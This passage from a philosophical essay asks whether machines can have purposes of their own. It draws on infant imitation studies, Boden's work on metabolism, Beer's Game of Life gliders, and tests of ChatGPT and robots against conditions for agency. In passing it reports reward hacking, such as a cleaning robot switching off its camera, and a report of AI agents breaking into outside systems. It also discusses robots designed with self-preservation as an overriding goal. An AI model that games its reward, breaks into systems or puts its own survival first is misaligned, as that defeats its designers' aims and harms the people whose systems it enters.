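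Meltzoff then tested whether the movements alone had suggested the result. Sixty more 18-month-olds saw a failed attempt to pull the dumbbell apart. Half saw a woman's hand slip off the ends. The rest saw a device with mechanical pincers grip the dumbbell, move outwards in the same way and slip off. Both groups watched for over 98 per cent of the demonstration, and no child fussed. Afterwards, 60 per cent of the children in the woman's group pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with only 10 per cent in the device group.

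The difference is large but hard to interpret. In the first experiment, 6 of the 20 children who had seen no attempt pulled the dumbbell apart. That is a higher rate than the 3 in 30 who did so after watching the device. The device may have put children off, though with so few children this could be chance. Because no group saw the device succeed, we can't tell whether children failed to see a goal in its movements or were less inclined to copy a machine.

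Meltzoff distinguished between a physical pattern with a likely end state, an action with a goal, and an intention in someone's mind. He thought the children saw more than a physical pattern, because the adult's failed attempts didn't form a series with success as the next step. But he couldn't say whether they attributed an intention to the adult or only saw a goal in the adult's actions. He doubted that they thought about plans an adult might form before acting.

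The demonstrations also show how wrong an attribution can be. As Meltzoff notes, the man in the first experiment was only pretending to try to pull the dumbbell apart. He intended it to stay in one piece, and so did the hidden experimenter who worked the pincers.

Huang and Charman (2005), in *Gradations of emulation learning in infants' imitation of actions on objects*, count four successful replications of the main result by other laboratories. In one of these, however, 12-month-olds seldom completed the failed acts. In another, by Susan Johnson, Amy Booth and Kirsten O'Hearn, 15-month-olds completed acts that a toy orangutan had failed to perform. So the model doesn't have to be human, and Meltzoff's device may have lacked cues such as a face or responsiveness to the child.

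The explanation is more controversial than the result. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, suspected that children were learning about the toys, not the adult. In one new condition, a screen hid the adult's actions, and children saw only how each toy looked before and after (or, for the buzzer, heard it). In another, the adult held the parts close together without joining them, such as holding the loop still about a centimetre from the prong. The percentages show how often children completed the act within 20 seconds.

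| What the child saw | Meltzoff, 18 months | Huang and colleagues, 19 months | Huang and colleagues, 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The completed act | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| A failed attempt | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| Only the start and the result | not tested | 48% | 39% |
| The parts held close together | not tested | not tested | 48% |
| Handling without an attempt | 20% | 25% | not tested |

Children who never saw an attempt did about as well as those who saw a failed one. When Huang and colleagues counted only the first thing each child did with a toy, children completed the act much less often after seeing a failed attempt than after seeing a completed one (32 per cent against 60 in the older group). They argued that a child who had grasped the adult's intention should have acted on it straight away. Huang and Charman later edited videos to show only the toy's movements. Infants of 17 months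 completed the act as often after these videos as after the full ones, but much less often when they saw only the adult's movements.

These results show that a child *can* complete the act without reading anyone's intention, but they are weaker evidence that the children in Meltzoff's experiment did so. With ten children in each group, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Seeing the result unsurprisingly helps, because it reveals the goal. A man who holds a loop in front of a prong for ten seconds may well look as if he means to hang it there.

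The dumbbell is the hardest case for the alternative explanation. Its parts don't move closer to the finished state during a failed attempt, whether a hand or a machine pulls on them, so children can learn equally little from the toy's movement in both cases. Learning about the toy therefore doesn't explain why children pulled it apart so much more often after seeing the woman. Huang and Charman also describe an earlier study by Malinda Carpenter and colleagues, in which 16-month-olds saw an adult perform two actions, saying "There!" after one and "Whoops!" after the other. Both actions had the same result, but the infants mostly copied the one that had seemed deliberate. Most likely, children of this age use both the movement of the toys and the apparent intentions of the person, and the toys' movement explains more of the results of Meltzoff's first experiment than he supposed.

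### What people attribute to chatbots and robots

Adults often attribute consciousness as well as goals to machines. Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT's capacity for experience. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) reports that two-thirds thought such tools had some degree of consciousness. More frequent users of ChatGPT tended to attribute more consciousness to it.

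The two-thirds figure includes everyone who gave a rating above the very bottom of the scale, even those who thought it barely possible that ChatGPT feels anything. Noemi Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked 838 Americans how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by particular dates. The median answer was 5 per cent for 2024 and 30 per cent for 2034. Among the study's 582 AI researchers, the medians were 1 per cent and 25 per cent. So most people don't rule out experience in machines, but far fewer than two-thirds believe machines have it now.

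People also separate thinking from feeling. In a 2007 survey, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked more than 2,000 people to compare the minds of various characters. A robot scored moderately on agency (capacities such as planning and self-control) and near zero on experience (capacities such as hunger and pain). *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) found that people who thought a model more intelligent were more willing to follow its advice, while those who attributed more experience to it were, if anything, less willing.

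People don't fully apply the intentional stance to robots, even for goals and beliefs. In 2019 Serena Marchesi and colleagues showed people pictures of a childlike robot called iCub in everyday scenes, such as reaching for an object, and asked them to rate its behavior on a slider from 0, for a wholly mechanical explanation, to 100, for a wholly mental one. The average answer was about 41. That could mean that people think robots have half-formed minds, or that they find both kinds of description useful and don't take the mental one literally. The ratings don't show which, because people can choose a mental explanation without believing it, just as Heider and Simmel's students may have been telling stories.

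Wittgenstein's remark is not much help with chatbots, because they resemble human beings in conversation and in hardly anything else. They don't flinch or look round when someone comes in. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan draws on Wittgenstein's later writings to ask whether it could ever make sense to call such systems conscious, given that their behaviour can be seen as role play. *Behaviourism's revenge* asks how far behaviour should guide us. It compares language models with imaginary aliens, but notes that the models' sophisticated behaviour, unlike the aliens', derives from our own.

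This affects how much the behaviour is worth as evidence. By Bayes' rule, observing a cue changes the odds that something has a feeling as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(cue, given the feeling) / P(cue, given no feeling)

Suppose that an animal in pain guards an injured leg 90% of the time, while one that feels nothing does so 3% of the time. Seeing an animal guard its leg then multiplies the odds that it is in pain by 30. A language model learns from human writing, in which people constantly say that they are sad or afraid. It would probably produce such sentences in the right places about as often whether or not it felt anything, so they hardly change the odds that it has feelings. This doesn't show that it has none. Settling the question would require evidence that learning from human writing doesn't already explain.

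## Whether a computer can have purposes or only simulate them

What a machine has learned to say from people is poor evidence about its inner life. Some philosophers think that the question of its purposes doesn't depend on behaviour at all, because of what a computer is. A simulated storm wets nobody, and simulated digestion digests nothing. If purposes depend on self-maintenance, the argument runs as follows:

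1. A system has purposes of its own only if it really maintains itself.
2. A simulated organism doesn't really maintain itself.
3. So a simulated organism has no purposes of its own, only simulated ones.

Searle remarked in 1980 that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. He was writing about understanding, but the same reasoning applies to purposes. In a simulation of digestion, the number for starch falls and the number for sugar rises, but no starch breaks down. Similarly, a program can lower a number called "energy" and delete a simulated creature when the number reaches zero, but no real creature has run out of energy.

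The standard reply is that a simulated calculator really adds. If someone types 7 + 5 into an on-screen imitation of a pocket calculator, the program shows 12, and they can use that figure on a tax return. Similarly, a program that simulates a chess player really plays chess.

The dispute is about whether having a purpose is more like adding or more like digesting. Anything that reliably gets from two numbers to their sum is adding, whatever it is made of, whereas digesting requires doing something to food.

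Steering has something in common with both. An autopilot in a flight simulator keeps only a simulated plane level, but the same program connected to a real plane keeps the real plane level. On the feedback account, purpose is like steering, so a program has real purposes when it controls something real. Dennett's account gives the same result, because the program's behaviour is just as predictable as a pilot's. When a language-model agent repairs a faulty program by trying different means, both the attempts and the repair are real. The storm comparison is relevant only to whether a purpose can be the system's own, and only if the first premise is true. It doesn't apply to purposive behaviour of this kind.

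The second premise is also doubtful. A computer that simulates a storm isn't wet, but it does go through real physical changes, and it warms the room. A simulated organism doesn't really eat, but that doesn't show that the pattern of activity in the computer can't maintain itself in some other way. Whether it can depends on what self-maintenance involves.

### Three meanings of metabolism

The British philosopher Margaret Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, examined this question for artificial life, or A-Life, the attempt to study life by building it in software, robots or new chemistry. Some A-Life researchers believe in "strong" A-Life, the view that virtual creatures could literally be alive. One of them, the botanist Tom Ray, created a virtual world called Tierra, whose inhabitants are strings of computer code that copy themselves and compete for memory. Shorter strings have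 an advantage because more of them fit in the same space. Some strings evolved without the instructions for copying and survived, like parasites, by using the code of others.

Ray's creatures reproduce and evolve, and one can describe both processes without mentioning matter or energy. Metabolism is harder to describe that way, so Boden distinguished three meanings of the word.

In the weakest sense, to metabolise is to depend on energy for one's existence. Ray and Christopher Langton, who shares his view, point out that virtual creatures meet this definition because they vanish if someone turns off the power. A picture on a television screen also meets it, for the same reason.

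A stricter sense of metabolism requires the individual to spend its own supply of energy on its activities. Around 1950 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which stopped what they were doing to recharge their batteries. They metabolise in this sense. Virtual creatures don't, because their energy supplies are only numbers, and the computer doesn't run short of electricity when one of them "starves". The abstract of the journal version, Boden (1999), states that this sense already excludes strong A-Life.

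Biologists mean something stricter still by metabolism. A metabolising creature uses matter and energy to build and maintain its own body, as well as to move it around. It has to make new molecules, store surplus energy, release it when needed and get rid of waste. This sense excludes Elmer and Elsie and the virtual creatures, because a person built their bodies and their activity doesn't renew those bodies. Boden thought the robots of her day lacked bodies in the full sense for the same reason, however well they moved around.

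Boden's best example was *Creatures*, a 1990s computer game in which players raise small animals called norns. Each norn has a simulated brain of about a thousand neurons and a simulated chemistry of 255 substances, which imitates the use of glucose, the effects of poison and the production of antibodies. Some players mourned when their norns died, but Boden said that norns had no actual glucose or metabolism. She said that words such as "eat" and "hungry" strictly needed inverted commas when applied to norns, but that "learn" did not, because a norn's behaviour really does change as a result of its history.

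Her use of inverted commas groups learning with addition, which a computer really does, and eating with digestion, which it only simulates. Wanting is hard to classify. A norn that "wants" food is in a state that makes it look for food and stop once it has eaten, and that state could be as real as its learning. But if wanting food requires needing it, the norn doesn't want food, because there is no food and the norn doesn't need any.

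Boden doesn't decide whether a computer can have purposes or only simulate them, because her conclusion is about life. She holds that metabolism in the biologists' sense is essential to life and that strong A-Life is therefore impossible. To extend this conclusion to purposes, one also has to show that only living things have them. She doesn't argue for that, and she rejects Maturana and Varela's claim that living is itself a form of cognition.

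Carbon may be the only element that forms enough stable and complex molecules for life, but she treats this as a question for chemists, not as part of what "life" means. On her view, an artefact based on some exotic chemistry could be alive if it metabolised. She also allows metabolism to be interrupted, so a frozen spore in which all activity has stopped needn't be dead if that activity can restart.

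### A pattern that keeps itself going

Boden describes a 1977 computer model in which about twenty rules make simulated molecules link into a closed membrane. The membrane keeps a catalyst inside and reseals when it breaks. Maturana and Varela didn't count the model as alive because its self-production didn't happen in physical space. The model represents a cell, so the storm comparison applies directly. The comparison is harder to apply to a glider in Conway's Game of Life, because a glider isn't a copy of anything in nature.

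Under Conway's rule, a cell comes on with exactly three "on" neighbours and stays on with two or three. A glider consists of five "on" cells, shown here as # at five successive moments:

```
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

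In the first step, the cell at the left end of the second row and the second cell of the bottom row turn on, because each has three neighbours on. The top cell and the one at the left end of the third row turn off, because each has only one neighbour on. The other three cells that were on stay on. After four steps the original shape has returned, one square further down and to the right.

The glider persists even though no cell belongs to it for long, because each arrangement of cells produces the next. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer proposed in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004) that this makes the glider a simple model of a self-producing system. The "off" cells around the five "on" cells also matter, because an extra "on" cell there would change the neighbor counts that determine the next arrangement. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014),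 Beer therefore treated these "off" cells as part of the glider and as its boundary.

Beer then worked out everything that could happen to a glider from one step to the next. Another 24 cells surround the boundary, and each can be on or off, which gives 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible surroundings. A glider alternates between two shapes, apart from rotations and reflections. It survives 72,440 of these surroundings in one shape and only 22,496 in the other, so more than 99.5 per cent are fatal in either case. Some of the surroundings it survives turn it in a new direction. Beer concluded that a glider's own organisation divides its possible surroundings into "good" and "bad" ones for it, a division that would not exist without the glider.

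Nobody programmed this division into the game. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, by Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, contrasts it with the usual practice of imposing the limits of survival from outside. The simulated bacterium whose weight falls by 0.05 at each step follows that practice, since it dies at zero only because the programmer chose that rule. The rules of the Game of Life don't mention gliders or specify when they die. Gliders don't need a designer either, since they also form by chance when the grid starts in a random state. Beer studied how their density then changes over time in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*.

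The limits of a glider's survival still depend partly on how an observer defines survival. Beer and colleagues count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organisation, and they acknowledge that the limits would shift if they counted a glider that broke up and immediately re-formed as having survived.

The glider is a pattern in a computer that keeps itself going without simulating something else that does. So self-maintenance in a computer isn't always simulated. This isn't yet a reason to think that a glider has purposes.

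A glider in the Game of Life faces few threats to its existence. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, use the glider to distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic precariousness. They argue that each kind depends on which aspects of a system are hardwired and which are emergent, and so liable to fall apart without continual upkeep. In the Game of Life, the grid and the rule are hardwired. A glider can break up into scattered cells, but the cells themselves can't break up, and the rule always applies. In an empty grid, the glider therefore needs no energy to keep travelling for ever, whereas a bacterium in pure water would starve.

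A critic may add that the glider does nothing to maintain the computer it runs on. A bacterium doesn't maintain the atoms it is made of or the laws of chemistry either. The relevant difference is that a computer's power supply needs upkeep, which people provide, while atoms need none.

The other problem is that Di Paolo's requirement of adaptivity calls for doing something about dangers, and the glider doesn't seem to. Beer questioned whether autopoiesis needs this addition. He observed that the surroundings a glider survives change its state, and that its new state affects what it can survive next, so it implicitly values its surroundings in different ways. But a knock that cracks a vase also changes which later knocks it can survive, even though a vase values nothing. Beer's results don't suggest that a glider's turns tend to take it away from danger.

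Since the grid has room for a general-purpose computer, it could in principle also contain a larger pattern that repairs damage, detects hazards and moves away from them. If only organisation matters, this pattern would have purposes of its own. Defenders of self-maintenance who find that absurd have to explain why purposes require real matter and energy, which the storm comparison doesn't do.

### Why hardware might matter

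In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger identifies three differences between organisms and algorithms. Organisms manufacture themselves and so set their own goals, above all staying alive, whereas people supply an algorithm's goals. Organisms have no separation between hardware and software. Organisms also live in a "large world", where information is scarce and ambiguous and many problems have no exact definition, while algorithms operate in a "small world" of well-defined data.

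He applies these differences to what he calls natural agency, which requires neither cognition nor intention and which he attributes to bacteria. He considers agency necessary for a mind but doesn't claim it is enough.

Jaeger grants that a program can imitate self-production, citing cellular automata and programming systems whose operations rewrite their own rules. He thinks the imitation will always be incomplete, mainly because of how a cell handles its own instructions. A computer reads a program without making the parts that do the reading, and the same program can run on many machines. In a cell, the genes specify the enzymes that read and copy the genes. Those enzymes work only when folded into the right shape, and the genes don't spell out the folding. It depends on the chemical conditions inside the cell, which the whole cell has to regulate. Jaeger concludes that the cell's "software"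 and "hardware" continually produce each other.

This difference between a cell and a laptop is real, but it is less clear what it has to do with purposes. If it matters because the cell makes its own machinery, it adds nothing to the difference in self-manufacture. If it matters for some other reason, Jaeger has to explain why a system can't have goals if its instructions could be copied to another machine. If engineers learned to record a dog atom by atom and build a duplicate from the record, the original dog would be as hungry as before.

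The contrast between large and small worlds is easier to challenge. A program receives everything as data in a fixed format, but the human eye also sends everything as impulses along a fixed set of nerve fibres, and people learn about a large world this way. If Jaeger means that algorithms handle vague problems badly, he is making a claim about performance, which was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now that language-model agents routinely work from loosely worded requests and ask what the user meant. If he means that algorithms can't have a large world however well they perform, the claim rests on the other two differences.

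In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, the philosopher Alex Kiefer (2025) gives hardware a more specific role. He thinks knowledge is easy to come by, because any physical trace can carry information for a reader with the right key. A desire, however, has to start an action from within, so he argues that a system has desires only if its thermodynamics, the flow of energy and the random jostling of its parts, directly drives its thinking.

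Engineers take great care to keep small voltage fluctuations in a digital computer from affecting its programs. In one long-established standard, a chip reads anything below 0.8 volts as a 0 and anything above 2 volts as a 1. A voltage can therefore vary between 0.1 and 0.5 volts without affecting the program, but if it varied much more, the program would fail. In living things, according to Kiefer, small fluctuations combine to produce large-scale action. He connects this with what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has called mortal computation, in which the software cannot outlive its hardware.

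Kiefer describes motivation in general as a tendency to keep possibilities open, within limits. One of his examples is a measure called empowerment, which is the information that an agent's actions (A) carry about the states that result (S):

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about where the agent will end up, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once its action is known. Suppose an agent stands where four corridors meet and chooses each of them equally often. If it always reaches the corridor it chooses, the measure is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If the floor is so icy that it slides into a random corridor whatever it does, the measure is 2 − 2 = 0. The measure is also 0 if three corridors are locked, because the agent can go only one way. An agent that raises the measure seeks situations in which many outcomes are possible and its actions control which one occurs.

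A programmer can make a simulated agent raise the same quantity, so the formula doesn't distinguish living things from programs. Kiefer accepts this and says that the principle must be true of the hardware, not only of the mathematics. But if someone connected an ordinary computer to a Geiger counter and let the random clicks choose its next move, physical fluctuations would help drive its actions, and it would still have no more desires than a lottery machine. Kiefer can answer that fluctuations work together at every scale in an organism but enter at a single point in the computer. This describes the difference fairly, but it doesn't explain why only fluctuations that work together should amount to desire.

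His account has trouble ruling things out, too. He calls life "higher-order fire" and treats an ordinary fire as a minimal case of it. He also grants that his definition of agency seems to exclude nothing, since the parts of every physical system fluctuate, including those in the chips that run a chatbot. He suggests that such a machine contains no coherent agent at the scale where we attribute intelligence to it.

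Kiefer cites reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose, as evidence that these systems lack lifelike motivation. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded when it sees no mess may learn to switch off its camera. But a man worried about money may leave his bank statements unopened, and people don't infer from this that he has no desires.

Even if Kiefer is right, his condition doesn't exclude all machines. He mentions experimental computers that calculate using random fluctuations in their own circuits, and he says his condition is sufficient as well as necessary. Taken literally, this means a suitable analogue device would have desires even if it never repaired or replaced any of its parts.

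### The parallel dispute about consciousness

Kiefer says his concern is motivation and value, not consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a related case about consciousness in a 2025 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. He defends biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and challenges the assumption that carrying out the right computation is enough for experience. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present course of development, but would become more plausible if artificial systems became more like brains or living things.

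Seth bases part of his case on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its predictions. He thinks the most basic predictions are about the state of the body, such as its temperature and heartbeat, and serve to keep the body alive. He believes that emotion and the sense of self grow out of this regulation of the body, and that in an organism the regulation extends down to the metabolism of single cells.

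Whether a machine has purposes is a separate question from whether it has feelings, so neither Seth's claims nor his critics' replies would settle it, even if correct. But both questions depend on what is special about living matter, so the replies to Seth are useful here.

The mathematician and philosopher Johannes Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth cites may not be unique to life. Kleiner does think hardware matters, since Kiefer lists him with Seth among those who trace the difference between conscious agents and their simulations to the relation between software and hardware. His objection applies equally to purposes. Analogue circuits change continuously, as brains do, and in some of them nobody can separate the program from the device. If these were the properties that mattered, a suitable circuit could have them just as a living body does.

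The biologist Michael Levin holds that nobody can yet say with confidence which materials a mind could be made of. This calls for caution about claims that silicon can never support a mind and claims that the right program would be enough, because defending either requires knowing which features of cells are responsible for our minds.

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, accepts the biological view of consciousness but rejects Seth's version, which is based on predictive processing. So the biological view doesn't depend on that theory. This may be an advantage, because computers can make and correct predictions. If prediction is what matters about the brain, a machine that predicts would seem to have it too. The case for biology then has to rest on the fact that the brain regulates a living body, or on physical features unrelated to prediction.

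### Carbon, bodies and organisation

People who say a computer can't have purposes of its own may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

None of the arguments considered here supports the most restrictive claim, that purposes require carbon chemistry. Boden would count a creature with an exotic chemistry as alive, and Jaeger says that living and non-living matter differ in organisation, not composition. Carbon might turn out to be the only element from which a self-maintaining creature can form by itself, but then it would matter because it allows such creatures to form. If explorers on another planet found something made of other elements that rebuilt itself and fled from danger, it would be strange to wait for a chemical analysis before deciding whether it was trying to get away.

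A more plausible claim is that purposes require a physical body that maintains itself, and the simulation argument fits this claim best. The claim excludes norns and probably gliders too, depending on how much upkeep a system has to do for itself. In its favour, a body's failure to maintain itself has real effects. A starving animal's tissues break down whatever anyone thinks about it, whereas a norn's owner can restore a saved copy and carry on as before. But the claim still assumes that only a being with something to lose can have purposes of its own, and the storm comparison also assumes this without supporting it.

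The third claim is that purposes require only a certain organisation, which might exist in a body or in a program. Functionalists usually mean an organisation of beliefs, desires and plans, so for them a computer can really have purposes, just as it can really add. One could also hold that the organisation has to be self-producing, in which case a sufficiently complex relative of the glider would qualify. But it is hard to say why self-production should matter if nothing physical is at stake. Without an answer, it is simpler to drop the requirement and accept the functionalist view.

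Suppose the self-repairing version of the robot that guards Dennett's sleeper makes even the chips in its head, but still runs on an ordinary digital program. It contains no carbon chemistry, but it has a physical body that maintains itself. Its program directs the making of the chips that run the program, which is very close to the loop that Jaeger finds in a cell. If it neglects its repairs, it will break down permanently. Kiefer's hardware argument implies that the robot has no desires, because its chips ignore small changes in voltage. Someone who thinks that purposes come from having an existence to maintain has no reason to agree, since the robot's existence depends on its upkeep as much as a bacterium's does.

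## Artificial systems tested against the conditions

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024; journal version 2025) tests ChatGPT against the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. It concludes that ChatGPT fails the first two and partly meets the third.

### Language models, condition by condition

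Unlike a bacterium, ChatGPT doesn't produce itself, and Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text that the program is processing, the trained network, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. People build and maintain the network and the hardware, and a user supplies the start of the text. Running the network doesn't change it, because its weights stay fixed once training ends.

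ChatGPT fails the normativity condition because programmers chose the error that training reduces, and because a bad answer doesn't threaten its continued existence. Barandiaran and Almendros also point out that it could often find an error in its earlier output when asked, but otherwise continued without correcting it. They grant that its output is "purpose-structured", since it learned from text that people wrote for purposes. For example, a recipe from ChatGPT has steps that lead to a cake, but on their view nothing in the process that produces the recipe is concerned with whether the cake gets made.

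Interactional asymmetry is less clear-cut. A bare language model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and Barandiaran and Almendros compare what follows to something rolling downhill. However, each word the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so the model partly shapes the conditions that determine its output. Engineers have strengthened this effect by giving models memory, ways of making and checking plans, tools such as web browsers, and other models to work with. These additions give a model more control over its interactions with its surroundings, much as notes and photographs help the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories, direct his own actions.

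### What longer tasks and memory change

Barandiaran and Almendros thought it too early to judge whether such agents could even work *as if* they were genuine agents, because small mistakes build up without supervision. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time and mistakes go uncorrected, a fifty-step task succeeds only about 36 per cent of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

Agents have since become far more reliable. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds at least half the time on 16-hour tasks, the longest its tests can reliably measure. An agent could hardly do this without catching many of its own mistakes, so the observation about unnoticed errors is out of date. The conclusion about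 normativity holds up better, because an agent that tests a program can discover that it has failed, but only relative to a request that came from someone else.

Artificial agents should now be judged more favourably on interactional asymmetry. A person still starts most agents and may choose their task, but the agent carries it out, selecting over several hours which files to open, which repairs to attempt and when to stop.

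Memory matters most for individuality. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a network of habits can make something an individual, just as a metabolism can. Suppose an agent writes in its notes that it should always run the tests first. At the next session it reads the note, follows it, and adds that this worked. The note now guides the agent's behavior, which in turn keeps the note in place, so the agent has a small self-sustaining habit. A model without memory could not have formed one this way.

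But a habit stored in notes is hardly precarious. A person's habit weakens if she stops exercising it, whereas a note left unread for ten years works as well as before. Engineers could make unused notes fade, as some memory systems already do, but that wouldn't show that the machine has purposes, since a path worn across a lawn also fades with disuse and has none. So memory weakens the argument that the machine contains no individual, but it doesn't establish that there is one whose existence sets a standard for what it does.

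### Whose goals are they?

The Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen reaches a similar verdict by asking where goals come from. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he calls AI systems "allopoietic", because they produce something other than themselves, and "allotelic", because their goals come from others. A chatbot can set itself steps towards a user's goal, but it has no values of its own for choosing a final goal. Training gives it what he calls acquired preferences. An organism's values come from its need to keep itself going, and natural selection has refined them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it.

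Heylighen's account raises a problem for his argument about origins. Animals, like models, didn't choose their preferences, such as a dislike of bitter berries. If natural selection can give an animal values that are still its own, a goal isn't someone else's just because it came from outside. He also describes how training teaches models to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. A model that refuses is acting on a preference that didn't come from the user and that the user may dislike.

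Functionalists answer, as they did about the architect and her client's hospital, that a goal's source doesn't settle whose goal it is. Suppose a dying man asks his daughter to carry on his campaign to save the village library. A year later she is chairing the meetings and has turned down a job abroad because of it. The goal is now hers because it guides her choices, survives setbacks and outweighs other things she wants. On this view, an artificial agent also has a goal of its own if one of its states plays that role. METR's August 2026 report on OpenAI agents that had broken into outside systems explained the attack by a motive in the agents themselves.

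Many artificial agents hold their goals much less firmly than the daughter does. A new sentence in the instructions can replace a goal with its opposite, while the campaigner would need a reason to give up. A functionalist can agree that such agents therefore have goals only weakly, but this is a difference of degree, and engineers could reduce it.

Heylighen's stronger point is that the outcome makes no difference to the machine. If the power fails, he says, an AI stops, and people in the data centre have to restore the supply. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* raises the related problem of who would judge whether an AI's actions had succeeded. If the creator is the judge, the paper regards the agency as the creator's too. But people also work to standards that others apply. An examiner decides whether a student has passed, though the student still has her own purpose in sitting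 the examination. On the self-maintenance account, she differs from the AI because she has a life that can go better or worse. That brings the dispute back to normativity, and Heylighen's term for goals that come from others doesn't settle it.

He also infers that chatbots have no feelings, because he thinks feelings require a living process that events can help or harm. Someone could reject this claim about consciousness and still agree with everything he says about goals.

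### Machines built to keep themselves steady

Engineers have been building machines that regulate their own condition since the 1940s. Ashby's homeostat consisted of four connected electrical units, each with a needle that had to stay near the middle of its range. *Mortal Computation* (2023) describes how, when a needle stayed out of range for too long, a switch kept changing the unit's connections to random settings until the machine stabilized. Each unit had 25 settings, so the four units had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. If one in twenty was stable, the machine would need about twenty tries on average to find one.

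The homeostat did more than a thermostat because it changed its own wiring when the existing wiring failed. In that respect it resembled an adaptive organism, which responds to the difference between better and worse conditions. But Ashby chose the range, and a needle that left it did the machine no harm, so the homeostat met the normativity condition only by a standard that came from him. It failed the individuality condition because it didn't produce or repair its parts, and it interacted with little in its surroundings besides the people who disturbed it.

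Di Paolo took up Ashby's idea in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000). People who wear goggles that turn the world upside down stumble at first but learn to manage. Di Paolo used artificial evolution to produce simulated two-wheeled robots, selecting them for reaching lights and for keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within certain bounds. When a neuron's activity left its bounds, its connections changed until the activity returned.

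He then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, which made them steer away from the lights. After a while, some robots steered towards lights again, although they had not evolved to handle the swap. Losing the light had made their neurons unstable, and the connections kept changing until the robots moved in a way that kept the neurons steady. In the robots that recovered, this movement again led to the light.

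These robots clearly meet interactional asymmetry within their simulated world, since they steer and learn to steer again. They also come closer than the homeostat to having a standard of their own, because a disturbance inside the robot, not an external error signal, drives the relearning. But the light does not benefit them. Approaching it goes together with internal stability only because Di Paolo selected robots in which it did, and he could have selected robots that were stable only in the dark. A robot also goes on existing even if its neurons stay outside their bounds forever.

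More recent designs connect the internal variables to something that a machine really needs. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reviews ways of making a robot monitor its own energy, heat or strain. One of them subtracts a cost for poor internal condition from the reward for the task:

reward = task reward − λ × internal cost

The constant λ sets the weight given to the robot's condition. Suppose λ is 1 and a delivery robot's battery should stay above 20 per cent, with a penalty of 1 for each percentage point below that. At 5 per cent, the penalty is 15. If delivering a parcel is worth 10, carrying on gives 10 − 15 = −5 and going to recharge gives 0, so the robot recharges. If its owner raises the value of a delivery to 50, carrying on gives 35, and the robot keeps delivering until its battery runs out.

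Candia-Rivera hopes that such a formula can prevent success at the task from making up for a severe internal failure. The example shows that simple subtraction doesn't guarantee this. The penalty would have to rise without limit as the battery ran down, or the robot would need a separate rule that overrode the task. Natural selection has in effect set a low λ for the Pacific salmon, which wears out its body to spawn, so an owner's ability to lower a robot's λ doesn't rule out the robot having a stake in its survival. A stronger reason to doubt that it has one is that an empty battery doesn't damage it. Candia-Rivera accepts that such machines have objectives imposed by design and act "without genuine concern".

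### Bodies that can break, and bodies that can grow

Most definitions of intelligence mention achieving goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio asked whose goals these were, and proposed robots that would have their own preservation as an overriding goal. The robots would be made of soft materials full of sensors, so that they could be damaged and could register the damage. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) builds on this proposal.

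This answers one of Heylighen's objections, his doubt that a robotic body would be enough for an AI, because an ordinary robot is hard, inert material that needs only electricity. A soft robot with torn skin is in a worse condition whatever its owner thinks, so it would meet the normativity condition more fully than the homeostat. It still wouldn't be an individual in the sense of *Defining Agency* if somebody else had to patch it.

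Man and Damasio also hoped that their robots would have something equivalent to feelings. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) shows why this requires a further argument. A robot vacuum cleaner restores its own condition when it returns to its charger, and the paper asks what distinguishes a robot with a low battery from one that feels *bad* about it. Damasio traces feelings to the regulation of the body, but a machine could regulate its body without feeling anything. If so, building Man and Damasio's robot would tell us more about purposes than about feelings.

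Other engineers have worked on bodies that replace their own parts. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built robots from bar-shaped modules. Each module weighs 280 grams, can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres, and has magnets at its ends for joining other modules. A process counts as robot metabolism only if the robot grows by its own movements, with help only from robots made of the same components, and receives no supplies except energy and robot parts.

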